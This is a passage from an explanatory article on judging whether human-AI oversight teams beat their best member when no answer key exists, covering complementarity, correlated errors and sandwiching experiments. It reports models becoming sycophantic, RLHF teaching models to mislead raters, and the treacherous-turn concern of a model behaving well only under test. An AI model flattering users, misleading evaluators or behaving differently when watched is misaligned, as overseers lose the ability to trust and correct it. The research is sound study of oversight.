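# Measuring whether human-AI oversight teams beat their members when there is no ground truth

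## What is an oversight team, and why might there be no answer key?

An oversight team consists of one or more humans and one or more AI systems that together judge whether an AI output is correct or acceptable. AI developers use these teams to evaluate their systems, monitor them, and produce ratings for training new ones. The teams include an AI because many outputs are now too long or technical for people to check unaided, and a human because AI checkers also make mistakes. Even so, a team may judge no better than its best member would alone. The simplest way to find out is to compare the verdicts of the team and each member with a list of correct answers, but often nobody has one.

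Suppose a chatbot answers a question, and one sentence of its answer gives the year a bridge opened. A human rater and an AI fact-checker that searches the web for evidence both judge whether the sentence is accurate. They form a simple two-member team, and each can also judge the same cases alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this task at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using sentences from the company's Gemini models. A gold label is an answer that people accept as correct for scoring. In this study, the gold labels were themselves judgments by high-quality human raters, who labelled single sentences because good labels for whole responses were harder to collect.

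A team can turn its members' work into one verdict in two basic ways. In hybridization, the human and the AI judge separately, and a rule picks or combines their answers. For example, the rule might keep the AI's verdict when the AI is confident and take the human's otherwise. In assistance, the human sees material from the AI before judging, such as its verdict, its reasoning or only the web pages it found. Anyone who has recorded the separate verdicts can work out afterwards what verdict any hybridization rule would have produced. Assistance changes the human's judgment, so measuring it takes a new round of judging.

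A team shows complementarity when it is more accurate than its best member. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this synergy and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight, above catching the AI's errors and taking over when it fails.

### What goes wrong when a team only looks better

One danger is that an organisation overrates its checkers and releases outputs it would otherwise have held back. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and many organisations treat a human check as the last safeguard. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

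The other danger is that wrong verdicts enter training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train the model to produce answers that would score well. AI judges now supply some of these ratings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes a common practice of keeping a training example only when enough AI judges agree on its label. If the judges wrongly agree that an answer is good, the model learns to produce more answers like it.

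OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how favourable ratings misled the company. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards. The update generally did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive acts, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its early assessment, the company attributed the problem to several changes in combination, so the thumbs ratings were probably not the only cause. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described the general problem to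 an audience in Toronto in November 2026, saying that getting a system to produce answers people like does not ensure that it pursues the goals they intended.

### Three situations without ground truth

People say that a task has "no ground truth" in three different situations. The answer may exist but take a lot of time or money to obtain. It may exist, but nobody can establish it yet. Or informed people might still disagree about it after seeing all the evidence.

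For much professional work, reliable answers are expensive to get. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on real occupational tasks, had experts compare finished pieces of work in their own field without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. An automated grader was faster and cheaper, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. When expense is the obstacle, researchers can pay outside experts to label a sample of cases and use statistical methods to combine those labels with cheaper verdicts on the rest. They can also borrow a task whose answers experts already know and withhold them from participants, as in sandwiching experiments, where non-experts work with an AI.

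For other questions, no amount of money can buy the answer today. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives two examples: the value of a chess position when the program plays better than any human, and the probability of a future event. Sometimes better evidence becomes available later. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas that came either from other experts or from a language model. Reviewers scored each idea before and after the work was done. The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more on every measure, and on many measures the human ideas ended up ahead. An expert panel that judged the ideas only on paper would therefore have produced a misleading answer key. The later scores were still reviewers' opinions, but they were informed by the results of the work.

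When waiting for the outcome is impractical, consistency checks can expose some mistakes. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2030 and a 20% chance by 2035 has made an error, whatever happens later. Passing such a check proves little, since consistent answers can still be wrong. Truth inference can also be used for these questions. It estimates both the correct answers and the judges' accuracies from votes alone, but it requires assumptions about how the judges err. Peer prediction also needs no answer key, because it scores a judge by how much its answers help to predict the answers of others.

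In other cases, there is no answer key because experts disagree about the answer. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists with similar training to rate 360 AI responses to mental health messages using a shared rubric. Their reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation, was between 0.087 and 0.295, depending on the quality they were rating. This statistic is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when they barely agree on how the responses differ; researchers typically want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists differed most on suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage. In interviews, they explained their ratings by coherent but incompatible clinical outlooks. One prioritized safety, another keeping the person engaged, and the third cultural context. Three raters are too few to show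 how common each outlook is, but the study does show that averaging expert ratings can produce a number that represents no expert's view.

Disagreement alone does not prove that an answer is contested. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe three reasons raters may disagree. They may interpret the task differently, lose concentration, or find two answers reasonable when the form allows only one. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. In their experiment, five commercial language models rated how toxic a system's outputs were. The judge selected by the usual method, which forces a single answer, performed 34% worse than the judge selected by their method. For contested questions, evaluators can also state whose judgment or which written rule they are using as the standard.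 Accuracy then means agreement with that standard, and a different standard may favour a different team.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a similar distinction for tasks in general. Uncertainty about the right output is resolvable if more information would remove it, as when further tests settle a medical diagnosis, and subjective if no information would, as with open-ended advice. Answers that are costly to obtain and answers that nobody can yet establish both fall under resolvable uncertainty, and a question can move between these two groups when a date passes or a new test becomes available. Many tasks involve both resolvable and subjective uncertainty. When the *GDPval* experts disagreed, for example, some may have overlooked a flaw while others preferred a different style of work.

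### Accuracy, error types and shared errors

The table below shows eight invented sentences, four accurate and four inaccurate. A human and two AI systems, A and B, each pass a sentence as accurate or flag it as inaccurate.

| Sentence | Gold label | Human | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accurate | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | accurate | pass | pass | pass |
| 3 | accurate | pass | pass | pass |
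| 4 | accurate | flag (false alarm) | pass | pass |
| 5 | inaccurate | pass (missed error) | flag | pass (missed error) |
| 6 | inaccurate | pass (missed error) | pass (missed error) | pass (missed error) |
| 7 | inaccurate | flag | pass (missed error) | flag |
| 8 | inaccurate | flag | flag | flag |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold labels. The human is right on five of eight sentences (62.5%), and each AI is right on six (75%). A false alarm is a flag on an accurate sentence, and a missed error is a pass for an inaccurate one. The human raises a false alarm on one of the four accurate sentences and misses two of the four inaccurate ones. Counting the two kinds of mistake separately is useful because a missed error in a medical summary may do far more harm than an unnecessary second look.

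Two judges are conditionally independent if, once the true answer is fixed, knowing whether one judge erred doesn't help predict whether the other did. The human and AI A each miss half of the four inaccurate sentences. If their errors are independent, both should miss the same sentence half of a half of the time, or one time in four. This is what happens, since sentence 6 is the only one they both miss. AI B also misses half, but these are the same two sentences the human misses. The human and AI B therefore miss sentences together twice as often as they would if their errors were independent, so their errors are correlated. The definition has to fix the true answer because any two competent judges will often agree simply by both being right.

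Correlated errors limit what a team can gain. Either the human or AI A is right on seven of the eight sentences, so a good rule for choosing between their verdicts could reach 87.5% accuracy. With AI B, at least one of the two is right on only six sentences, and AI B gets six right alone, so no rule for choosing between their verdicts can beat AI B.

Without the gold labels, the second pair would look like the better team, because the human agrees with AI B on seven of eight sentences and with AI A on only five.

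### Why approval, confidence and agreement are not accuracy

When a team approves more outputs than it used to, the outputs may have improved, or their faults may have become harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers before and after RLHF, with three minutes for a question about a long text and ten for a computer program. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the question task and by 14.3 points in programming, but correctness barely increased. In one version of the question task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models were small by present standards, and the raters had no AI to help them. In the programming task, the researchers also designed the training reward to imitate the simple tests that raters tended to write.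 The risk is more general, though, because training on approval rewards a convincing mistake as much as a correct answer.

Confidence is a poor guide too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks, and the instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functions. People failed to fix such defects in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those failures (79%) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they succeeded and 4.12 when they failed. Time on the task separated the outcomes much better, at 10.8 minutes for successes and 5.8 for failures. A confidence score can still be useful, but someone must first compare it with at least some gold labels, as Jain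 and colleagues did for their AI fact-checker.

Agreement inside the team would be strong evidence if the members were reasonably accurate and erred independently, but AI judges often make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies, each 91% to 93% accurate, and found that they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although some of that gap may reflect weaker models in the vote. Human and AI errors may overlap less than those of two AIs, which is a large part of the argument for mixed teams. AI assistance can undo that advantage, since reading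 the AI's verdict first may itself lead a rater to agree with it.

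## What must a team beat to count as better than its members?

A team shows complementarity when this difference, measured on the same cases, is above zero:

gain = team accuracy − accuracy of the best member

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) states the same definition in terms of errors, as the best member's loss minus the team's loss. The team and its members must judge the same cases, because a team given only hard cases may score below a member given easy ones, even if the team is the better judge. Each member must also work alone, since a human who has read the AI's verdict is already part of a team.

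Many studies test a weaker claim, that a human with AI help beats a human without it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this augmentation and reserves "synergy" for beating both members. In a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations on average did not beat both. Augmentation can occur without synergy. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people marked arousals, which are brief awakenings, in sleep recordings. Everyone did better with the AI than without it, but the AI alone did better than any of them did with its help. The AI may have had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of labels that the researchers used for scoring.

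Earlier research on AI explanations had a similar problem. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports that explanations had improved team accuracy only when the AI alone would have beaten the team. The study therefore used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that the team had a better chance of beating both. Explanations raised team accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the net improvement was minimal.

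The weaker comparison is still useful when a law or policy requires a human to decide, because an organisation can use it to judge whether to give that human an AI. The comparison can't show that the human improves on the AI.

Complementarity compares a team with its members, so it doesn't show how good the team is in absolute terms. Ferrario and colleagues point out that two poor judges can form a complementary team that is still poor, and that no team can beat a perfect member. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting the scores of humans, AIs and mixed teams as well as the gaps between them. It also recommends stating how skilled the humans were, since the gaps depend on it.

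### A worked example

Suppose a human and an AI separately judge whether each of 100 outputs is accurate.

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 60 | 15 |
| **AI wrong** | 8 | 17 |

The AI scores 75 and the human 68, so the team has to beat 75. Any rule that chooses between their answers can score at most 83, which is 8 points more than the AI, because only the human is right in 8 cases. To score 83, the rule would have to settle all 23 disagreements correctly. Tossing a coin would settle about half of them correctly and bring the team to 71.5, below the AI alone. To beat the AI, the rule has to settle at least 16 of the 23 correctly.

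Correlated errors have already lowered this ceiling. If the two members erred independently, and equally often on accurate and inaccurate outputs, they would both be wrong on only 8 cases (25% of 32%), and the ceiling would be 92. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), a real team beat both of its members by only about 3–4%. One of the main reasons was that it had little room to improve, since there were few cases that only one member could get right.

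The team can recover some of the last 17 cases only through real deliberation. Ferrario and colleagues distinguish selecting one of two existing answers from exchanging information, which can produce a third. When the only possible verdicts are "accurate" and "inaccurate", there is no third answer, so the members would have to overturn a verdict they had both reached. They can do this when one of them knows a fact and the other sees why it matters.

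Discussion can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. Suppose the team correctly answers 56 of the 60 cases that both members had right, 14 of the 15 that only the AI had right, 4 of the 8 that only the human had right, and 4 of the 17 that both had wrong. It scores 78, which is 3 points more than the AI alone. But with only 100 cases, the standard error of that gain (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is about 3.6 points. It would have been about 6 if the team and the AI had judged separate sets of cases, which is another reason to use the same ones.

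### Choosing a fair baseline

A team that uses two humans should be compared with a baseline that does too, or the extra human may explain the gain. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a rule in which a human and an AI judge separately and a second human decides when they disagree. Suppose the second human is right on 68% of the 23 disagreements in the example. The team then scores about 75.6, slightly more than the AI. A majority vote of three humans who are each right 68% of the time would score about 75.8 if their errors were independent, so the team beats either member alone but narrowly loses to three humans without AI.

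On six existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, Berger and colleagues found that the rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a three-human majority and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. This comparison doesn't show that the rule beat the AI. In their mathematical analysis, the rule beats the human majority but loses to the AI alone when everyone's verdicts are highly correlated and the AI is the better judge. Conditions are best for beating both when the AI is slightly more accurate than the humans and the verdicts overlap little.

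The AI should also get more than one attempt at each question, because a language model's answers can vary and a single one may understate what it can do. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, an AI always gets 60 right, always gets 15 wrong, and gets each of the other 25 right on 60% of its attempts. It averages 75 correct on a single attempt. A majority vote over many attempts would get nearly all of those 25 right and score about 85, which is more than any rule could achieve by choosing between the two original answers in the table. Majority voting removes random errors but not consistent ones, and it lowers accuracy on questions that the AI usually gets wrong.

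Sometimes simply correcting the human's answers produces the same gain as combining them with an AI's. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) combined human forecasts of events with forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5 models. This reduced the mean squared error from 0.514 for the human forecasts to 0.154 for the combination, but statistically adjusting the human forecasts without any AI also reduced it to 0.154.

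Teams also take time and money. Ferrario and colleagues subtract these from the gain, using a conversion rate that the organisation sets. If discussing 100 cases takes 10 extra hours, and the organisation wants at least one more correct verdict for every two hours of work, the team must gain at least 5 correct verdicts. The team that gained 3 is more accurate than its best member but not worth the extra time. An equivalent test gives the best member the same budget and measures what it achieves. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends the theory from one human and one AI to several agents. For these larger teams, a sensible baseline also includes the best smaller team, because a third member may add expense without improving accuracy.

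Picking the best member after seeing the scores makes the baseline too high. Suppose ten raters are each truly 75% accurate, and their errors on 100 cases are independent. The highest scorer will get about 82 cases right on average. A team with a true accuracy of 80% would then usually appear to lose to its best member, although it is truly five points more accurate than each of them. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the best member on one set of labelled cases and scoring it on another. They should choose the team's combination rule the same way, because trying twenty rules and reporting the best score will overstate what the team can do.

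The best judge may also change when false alarms and missed errors carry different penalties. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that deducts 100 points for being caught in the rain without an umbrella and 50 for carrying one on a dry day. The table below splits the worked example's errors into the two kinds and totals their penalties.

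| | False alarms | Missed errors | Cost if equally bad | Cost if a missed error is twice as bad | Cost if a missed error is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5 | 20 | 25 | 45 | 85 |
| Human | 20 | 12 | 32 | 44 | 68 |
| Team after discussion | 5 | 17 | 22 | 39 | 73 |

The team is the best choice in the first two cost columns. In the last column, the human alone is better, even though the human is the least accurate of the three. Developers can often adjust an AI to raise more alarms and miss fewer errors, so they should make that adjustment before using it as the baseline.

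Guo and colleagues also calculate the best result achievable with the available information, which can be well below the ceiling of 83. In this table, every disagreement is a case that the human flags and the AI passes. The AI is right on 15 of them and the human on 8. To someone who sees only the two verdicts, all 23 cases look alike, so the most accurate policy is to follow the AI every time. That gives 75, which is no better than the AI alone. To do better, the team needs information that separates the 8 from the 15, such as the subject of the output or how confident each member was.

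### Why confidence alone cannot guarantee a gain

A team can use confidence by averaging its members' probabilities or following whoever is more certain. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that no rule of this kind is safe in every situation. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions scored by accuracy. Each member gives a calibrated probability, which means, for example, that exactly 90% of the cases it rates at 90% turn out to be positive. A fixed rule then turns these probabilities into a verdict, using no other information.

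Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the worst member in any situation. This is much easier than beating the best member. They show that a reliable rule must always follow the same member, except when another member is completely certain. Any other rule will do worse than every member in some situations.

In this invented example with 100 outputs, each member gives the probability that an output is inaccurate and flags the output if the probability is above 50%. The last two columns show how many outputs really are inaccurate in two possible datasets, X and Y.

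| Outputs | Human's probability | AI's probability | Inaccurate in X | Inaccurate in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% | 90% | 45 | 40 |
| 5 | 90% | 40% | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 40% | 90% | 0 | 5 |
| 45 | 40% | 40% | 20 | 15 |

Both members are calibrated and 75% accurate in both datasets. Averaging their probabilities gives 65% when they disagree, so the team flags those ten outputs. It scores 80 in Y and 70 in X. A rule that flags an output only when both members would flag it scores 80 in X and 70 in Y. The members' probabilities are identical in the two datasets, so nobody can tell which rule to use without gold labels for some of the disagreements.

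A team can avoid the theorem's conclusion in several ways. One member can make all the decisions while the other overrides only when it is certain, because a calibrated judge who gives a probability of 100% is always right. A probability of 95% is not enough, since that judge may be wrong much more than 5% of the time when the other member disagrees. A team can also learn from labelled cases when to trust each member, or rely on the members' errors being independent if it has good reason to expect that. The theorem doesn't cover discussion or rules that use information about the case itself. It also describes only the worst case, so a simple average may still work well on many real tasks.

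### How much the members' errors and information overlap

Two weak judges can be very useful together if their evidence is independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If only one is consulted and flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, it is 83.1%. But if the AI only repeats what the doctor saw on the same X-ray, the chance is still 6.5%.

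A doctor who treats the second flag as independent confirmation would be far too confident. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues show that, for common measures of loss such as squared error, the benefit of giving a person an AI's help equals the value of the AI's new information minus the harm from using it badly. When the harm is larger, the person would be better off without the AI.

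In their model, the human and the AI each draw on a pool of clues to estimate a number. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. If the human treats the AI's estimate as independent of their own and the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI improves the human's estimate. Above one half, a weak AI makes the estimate worse and only a stronger one helps. For example, if the overlap is 60% and the human's own clues are as informative as what everyone knew beforehand, the assisted human beats both the human alone and the AI alone only when the AI's information is between 0.4 and about 1.2 times as precise as the human's. Below that range the human should work alone, and above it the AI should. At an overlap of 75% or more, the assisted human can't beat both, however precise the AI's information is.

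In this model, a human who used the AI's information perfectly would always gain from it. The model also assumes that people never learn to allow for the overlap. Still, it gives a reason to repeat a comparison whenever the AI improves, because a team that beat the old AI may lose to the new one.

Byun and Wilder studied a careful decision-maker who doesn't know exactly how good the AI is. This person knows how accurate their own estimates are and how they relate to the AI's, but knows only a minimum for how well the AI tracks the truth. If the human's and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, so that the AI tends to be too low when the human is too high, there is a way of using the AI that is certain to reduce the average squared error. If the errors are positively correlated, this guarantee exists only when

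γ < δ × (share of the variation in the human's estimates that is noise)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two members' errors, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. If δ is 0.5 and 60% of the variation in the human's estimates is noise, γ must be below 0.3. If only 20% is noise, γ must be below 0.1. The guarantee therefore allows less overlap in errors when the human is more skilled. It also covers only the weaker claim, since it compares the team only with the human.

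Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between human errors and those of the GPT-5 models. It was 0.963 for forecasts of future events and 0.216 for predictions of social science experiments. They tried prompting the models to correct for human mistakes or to reason differently from other forecasters. Across 12 combinations of prompt and task, the correlation became negative only once, when they asked for contrarian reasoning about the experiments. The combined error in that case was 0.00490, compared with 0.00524 for the adjusted human forecasts. Prompting did not reliably make these models complement people, though newer models may make different mistakes.

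### A gain on average may not be a gain for anyone

Researchers often compare the average team score with the average human score and the AI's score. This can show a gain even when no team beats its better member. Suppose the AI scores 70, half the people score 60 alone, and the other half score 80, so the average human also scores 70. When they can use the AI, the weaker people copy it and score 70, while the stronger people ignore it and still score 80. The average team then scores 75, which is 5 points above both the average human and the AI, although each team only matched its better member.

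Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, looked for this effect in a classroom experiment. Sixty-nine people played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop and were scored on profit. In one condition, players saw a standard ordering algorithm's recommendation. In another, they saw a recommendation and reasoning from a language model that had used the algorithm. Players averaged 0.534 with the language model and 0.466 without it, and the model alone scored 0.482. Averaged over the three games, the gain over the better baseline, the model alone, was about 0.05, or 10%.

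To find out whether a particular person gained, the researchers would need that person's score on the same game both with and without the model. Each person played each game only once. Baek and colleagues instead proved a lower bound on the share of people who gained, by comparing the scores of different people. For people who played without the model, they took the higher of the person's own score and the model's. Suppose this figure is above 50 for only 20% of them, while 60% of the people who played with the model score above 50. At most 20% of people could have passed 50 without teamwork, so at least 40% must have gained from it. The bound is the largest such gap at any score:

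share who gain ≥ the largest value of [Fₐ(t) − F_b(t)]

Fₐ(t) is the share of people whose better solo option scores t or less, and F_b(t) is the share whose team scores t or less.

The bounds for the three games were 60.5%, 30.2% and 35.9%. The average gain per person was clearly positive only in the first game, at 0.048. In the second it was −0.012, so some people probably gained while others would have done better working alone or accepting the model's recommendation.

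These bounds are less certain than they look. Only about 23 people played each game in each condition, and the 95% interval for the second game runs from 12% to 58%. The largest gap between two small groups is never negative and is usually above zero by chance, so an interval that excludes zero is weak evidence here. People in the "human alone" condition also had the algorithm's advice, so the experiment measured what the language model added for people who already had that advice.

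## How does a sandwiching experiment work, and how far do its results carry?

In a sandwiching experiment, the team works as if there were no answer key, and the researchers then score its answers against a key they had kept hidden.

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The AI is sandwiched between two groups of people, one less capable than the AI at the task and one more capable, and the goal is to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. Cotra was thinking about language models such as GPT-3, which had been trained on a huge amount of medical text but tended to answer health questions like a random internet user. One of Cotra's examples was translation between English and French, supervised by people fluent in only one of the languages.

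### The design step by step

Suppose researchers want to know whether people who can't read French can judge translations from French with an AI's help. Bilingual translators have already marked 300 translations as accurate or inaccurate.

The researchers first check that the task forms a sandwich. On 100 of the translations, people who don't know French are right 60% of the time, the AI 75%, and a second group of bilingual translators 95%. If the AI were as accurate as the translators, the translators could not reliably catch its mistakes.

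The participants then work with the AI on another 100 translations, without the key or help from experts. They might ask the AI to explain single words, or ask it the same question again in a new conversation. They keep changing their method until they are convinced it works. Finally, they use it on the last 100 translations, and the researchers check the answers against the key. If the team gets 83 right, it has closed 8 of the 20 points between the AI alone and the translators.

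The researchers should check the answer key only once for each method. On a real task without gold labels, nobody could tell the participants whether their method worked, so deciding when to trust it is part of the skill that the experiment measures. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes this as an inner loop, in which participants improve their method without feedback, and an outer loop, in which experts evaluate the result and researchers use what they learn to design the next method. The aim is to find methods that work on the first attempt, so that people can eventually use them where no expert can check.

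Matching the experts is a higher standard than complementarity, since both members start below expert level.

For open-ended work, experts can evaluate the finished product instead of supplying a list of answers. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user who can't fully specify or check a piece of software works with a language model to produce it. An expert who took no part in the work then judges how closely the result matches what the user wanted.

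### The first demonstration

Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment at Anthropic, using a chat model with 52 billion parameters. One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story.

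Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions while chatting with the model however they liked, then a different 100 without it.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, one answer | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Human with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four humans voting, without the model | 66.0% | 50.0% |
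| Four humans voting, each with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individuals with the model beat its best solo score by about 10 points on both tasks, closing roughly 40% of the gap to the experts. The participants learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option separately, restarting the conversation each time, to check whether the model's answers were consistent. On the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

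The experiment departed from the full design in several ways. Participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it. The researchers used existing answer keys instead of live experts, and they revealed the correct answer after each question. Accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work, so this feedback probably didn't inflate the scores much. But because of it, participants never had to decide for themselves whether their method was working.

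The researchers also left out one person from each group who did far better than the others and beat the model, scoring 84% and 89% alone. Sandwiching requires participants who do worse than the model, so including these two would have violated the design. But both did better without the model than the other four did with it, even when those four voted. The result therefore applies to people who lack the relevant skill, and a developer who could hire the two excluded people might not need the team. The different question sets also add some uncertainty, since one person's score on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4 points.

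The participants also became too confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the model's help, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the combined vote of four assisted participants reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims because they didn't know enough to check them.

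### Weaker models in place of people

Experiments with people can take weeks to set up. In artificial sandwiching, a weaker model takes the place of the non-expert, so researchers can test a new method in hours. Anthropic has done this, using a strong model to represent future systems that people may struggle to oversee. It measures success by how much of the gap the method closes between the weak model's performance and the strong model's upper limit.

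But a weak model may be a poor substitute for a person. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges outperformed model judges under every oversight method tested. A sandwiching experiment also fails to test oversight if the strong model is more capable and always tries to help, because the weak model can then do well by copying it. Researchers often deal with this by telling the strong model to defend a wrong answer.

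*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an experiment in which a team at New York University found this difficult. The judges, five people with no programming experience, saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to pick the correct one. In some cases, two AIs debated, each defending one output. In others, called consultancies, a single AI defended an output that the researchers had picked at random. The team wanted an AI that could exploit the judges' ignorance, so it expected the judges to have low accuracy in the consultancies if the setup was valid.

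In the first pilot, which used GPT-4 Turbo, the judges were right in all ten consultancies and eight of ten debates. In the second, which used Claude 3 Opus and harder questions, they were right in nine of ten consultancies and eight of ten debates. The judges in the second pilot gave the correct answer an average probability of 87.5% when the consultant argued against it, but only 65.6% when the consultant argued for it.

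The judges were highly accurate mostly because the models were bad at defending wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo justified one by calling it a metaphorical reading of the code, and a consultant in the second pilot claimed that 14 is less than 5. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and sometimes switched sides. Harder questions reduced the refusals, but the models arguing for correct answers then made more mistakes too. The team abandoned the project in that form and concluded that the setup was invalid, not that debate had failed.

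Researchers can avoid this problem by letting the strong model make its own mistakes. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had strong models answer coding and logic problems and defend their answers to weaker models acting as judges. Programs could check every answer, so the researchers knew which ones were correct. Adding an independent critic helped the judge in three of five model pairs, but the researchers say they don't yet know whether this would carry over to less clear-cut tasks.

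### From a task with a key to a task without one

Suppose a team beats both of its members in a sandwiching experiment. To conclude that it would also beat them on a task without an answer key, we have to assume that the two tasks are alike in everything that affects the team's advantage.

Difficulty matters because the same team can gain on some cases and lose on others. For example, a team might score 10 points more than the AI, its best member, on claims that people can look up, and 5 points less on claims they can't. If people can look up 80% of the claims, the team gains 7 points overall. If they can look up only 20%, it loses 2. Tasks with answer keys probably contain more claims that people can look up, since those are easier to label. Participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues found the model less useful for interpreting stories than for finding facts in them, because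 it made up more when a question was open to interpretation. Researchers can measure the gain separately for each kind of case and reweight the results to match the new task, but only if the experiment included enough cases of every kind.

The AI may also make different kinds of errors. A multiple-choice question always lists the right answer, while a research plan can fail because it leaves something out. Even when a task has an answer key, the key may not measure what matters. When Elasky and colleagues tried mathematics problems, the models often reached the correct final answer through nonsensical steps. Rejecting such a solution would count as an error under a key that lists only final answers, but it would be the right decision on an unsolved problem, where the judge has only the reasoning to evaluate.

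A result is also specific to the people, the model and the method used. Participants learn which of a model's statements they can rely on, and a new version may have different weaknesses. Changing the method can matter as much as changing the model. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* argues that existing experiments on debate don't generalise to other ways of overseeing AI.

A model's incentives may be the hardest thing to reproduce. The model in the 2022 experiment had learned to be helpful, and its false claims were ordinary mistakes. Wen and colleagues found that training on approval can make a model's mistakes more convincing. A more serious worry, known as the treacherous turn, is that a model could behave well whenever it might be under test and pursue other aims later. Cotra conceded that sandwiching projects were not designed to solve this problem, but replied that smaller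 deceptions would probably come first and give researchers a chance to study them, but this only works if researchers notice the smaller deceptions.

Finally, the answer key may have leaked into the AI's training data. An AI that has memorised the answers will score too well, and so will anyone who copies it. This exaggerates how much people gain from using the AI compared with working alone, and can hide a team's advantage over the AI by leaving less room for improvement. New questions reduce the risk. Elasky and colleagues collected olympiad problems from the preceding few months and found that models still combined correct answers with nonsensical steps, so memorised solutions probably didn't explain that pattern.

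Researchers can test part of this argument by developing a method on several tasks with answer keys, then scoring it on another that differs in subject and difficulty. If a gain found in law also appears in medicine, it is more likely to appear on a task without an answer key. This test can't rule out strategic deception, because a model that behaves well only when tested would pass.

### When the AI is far more capable than its overseer

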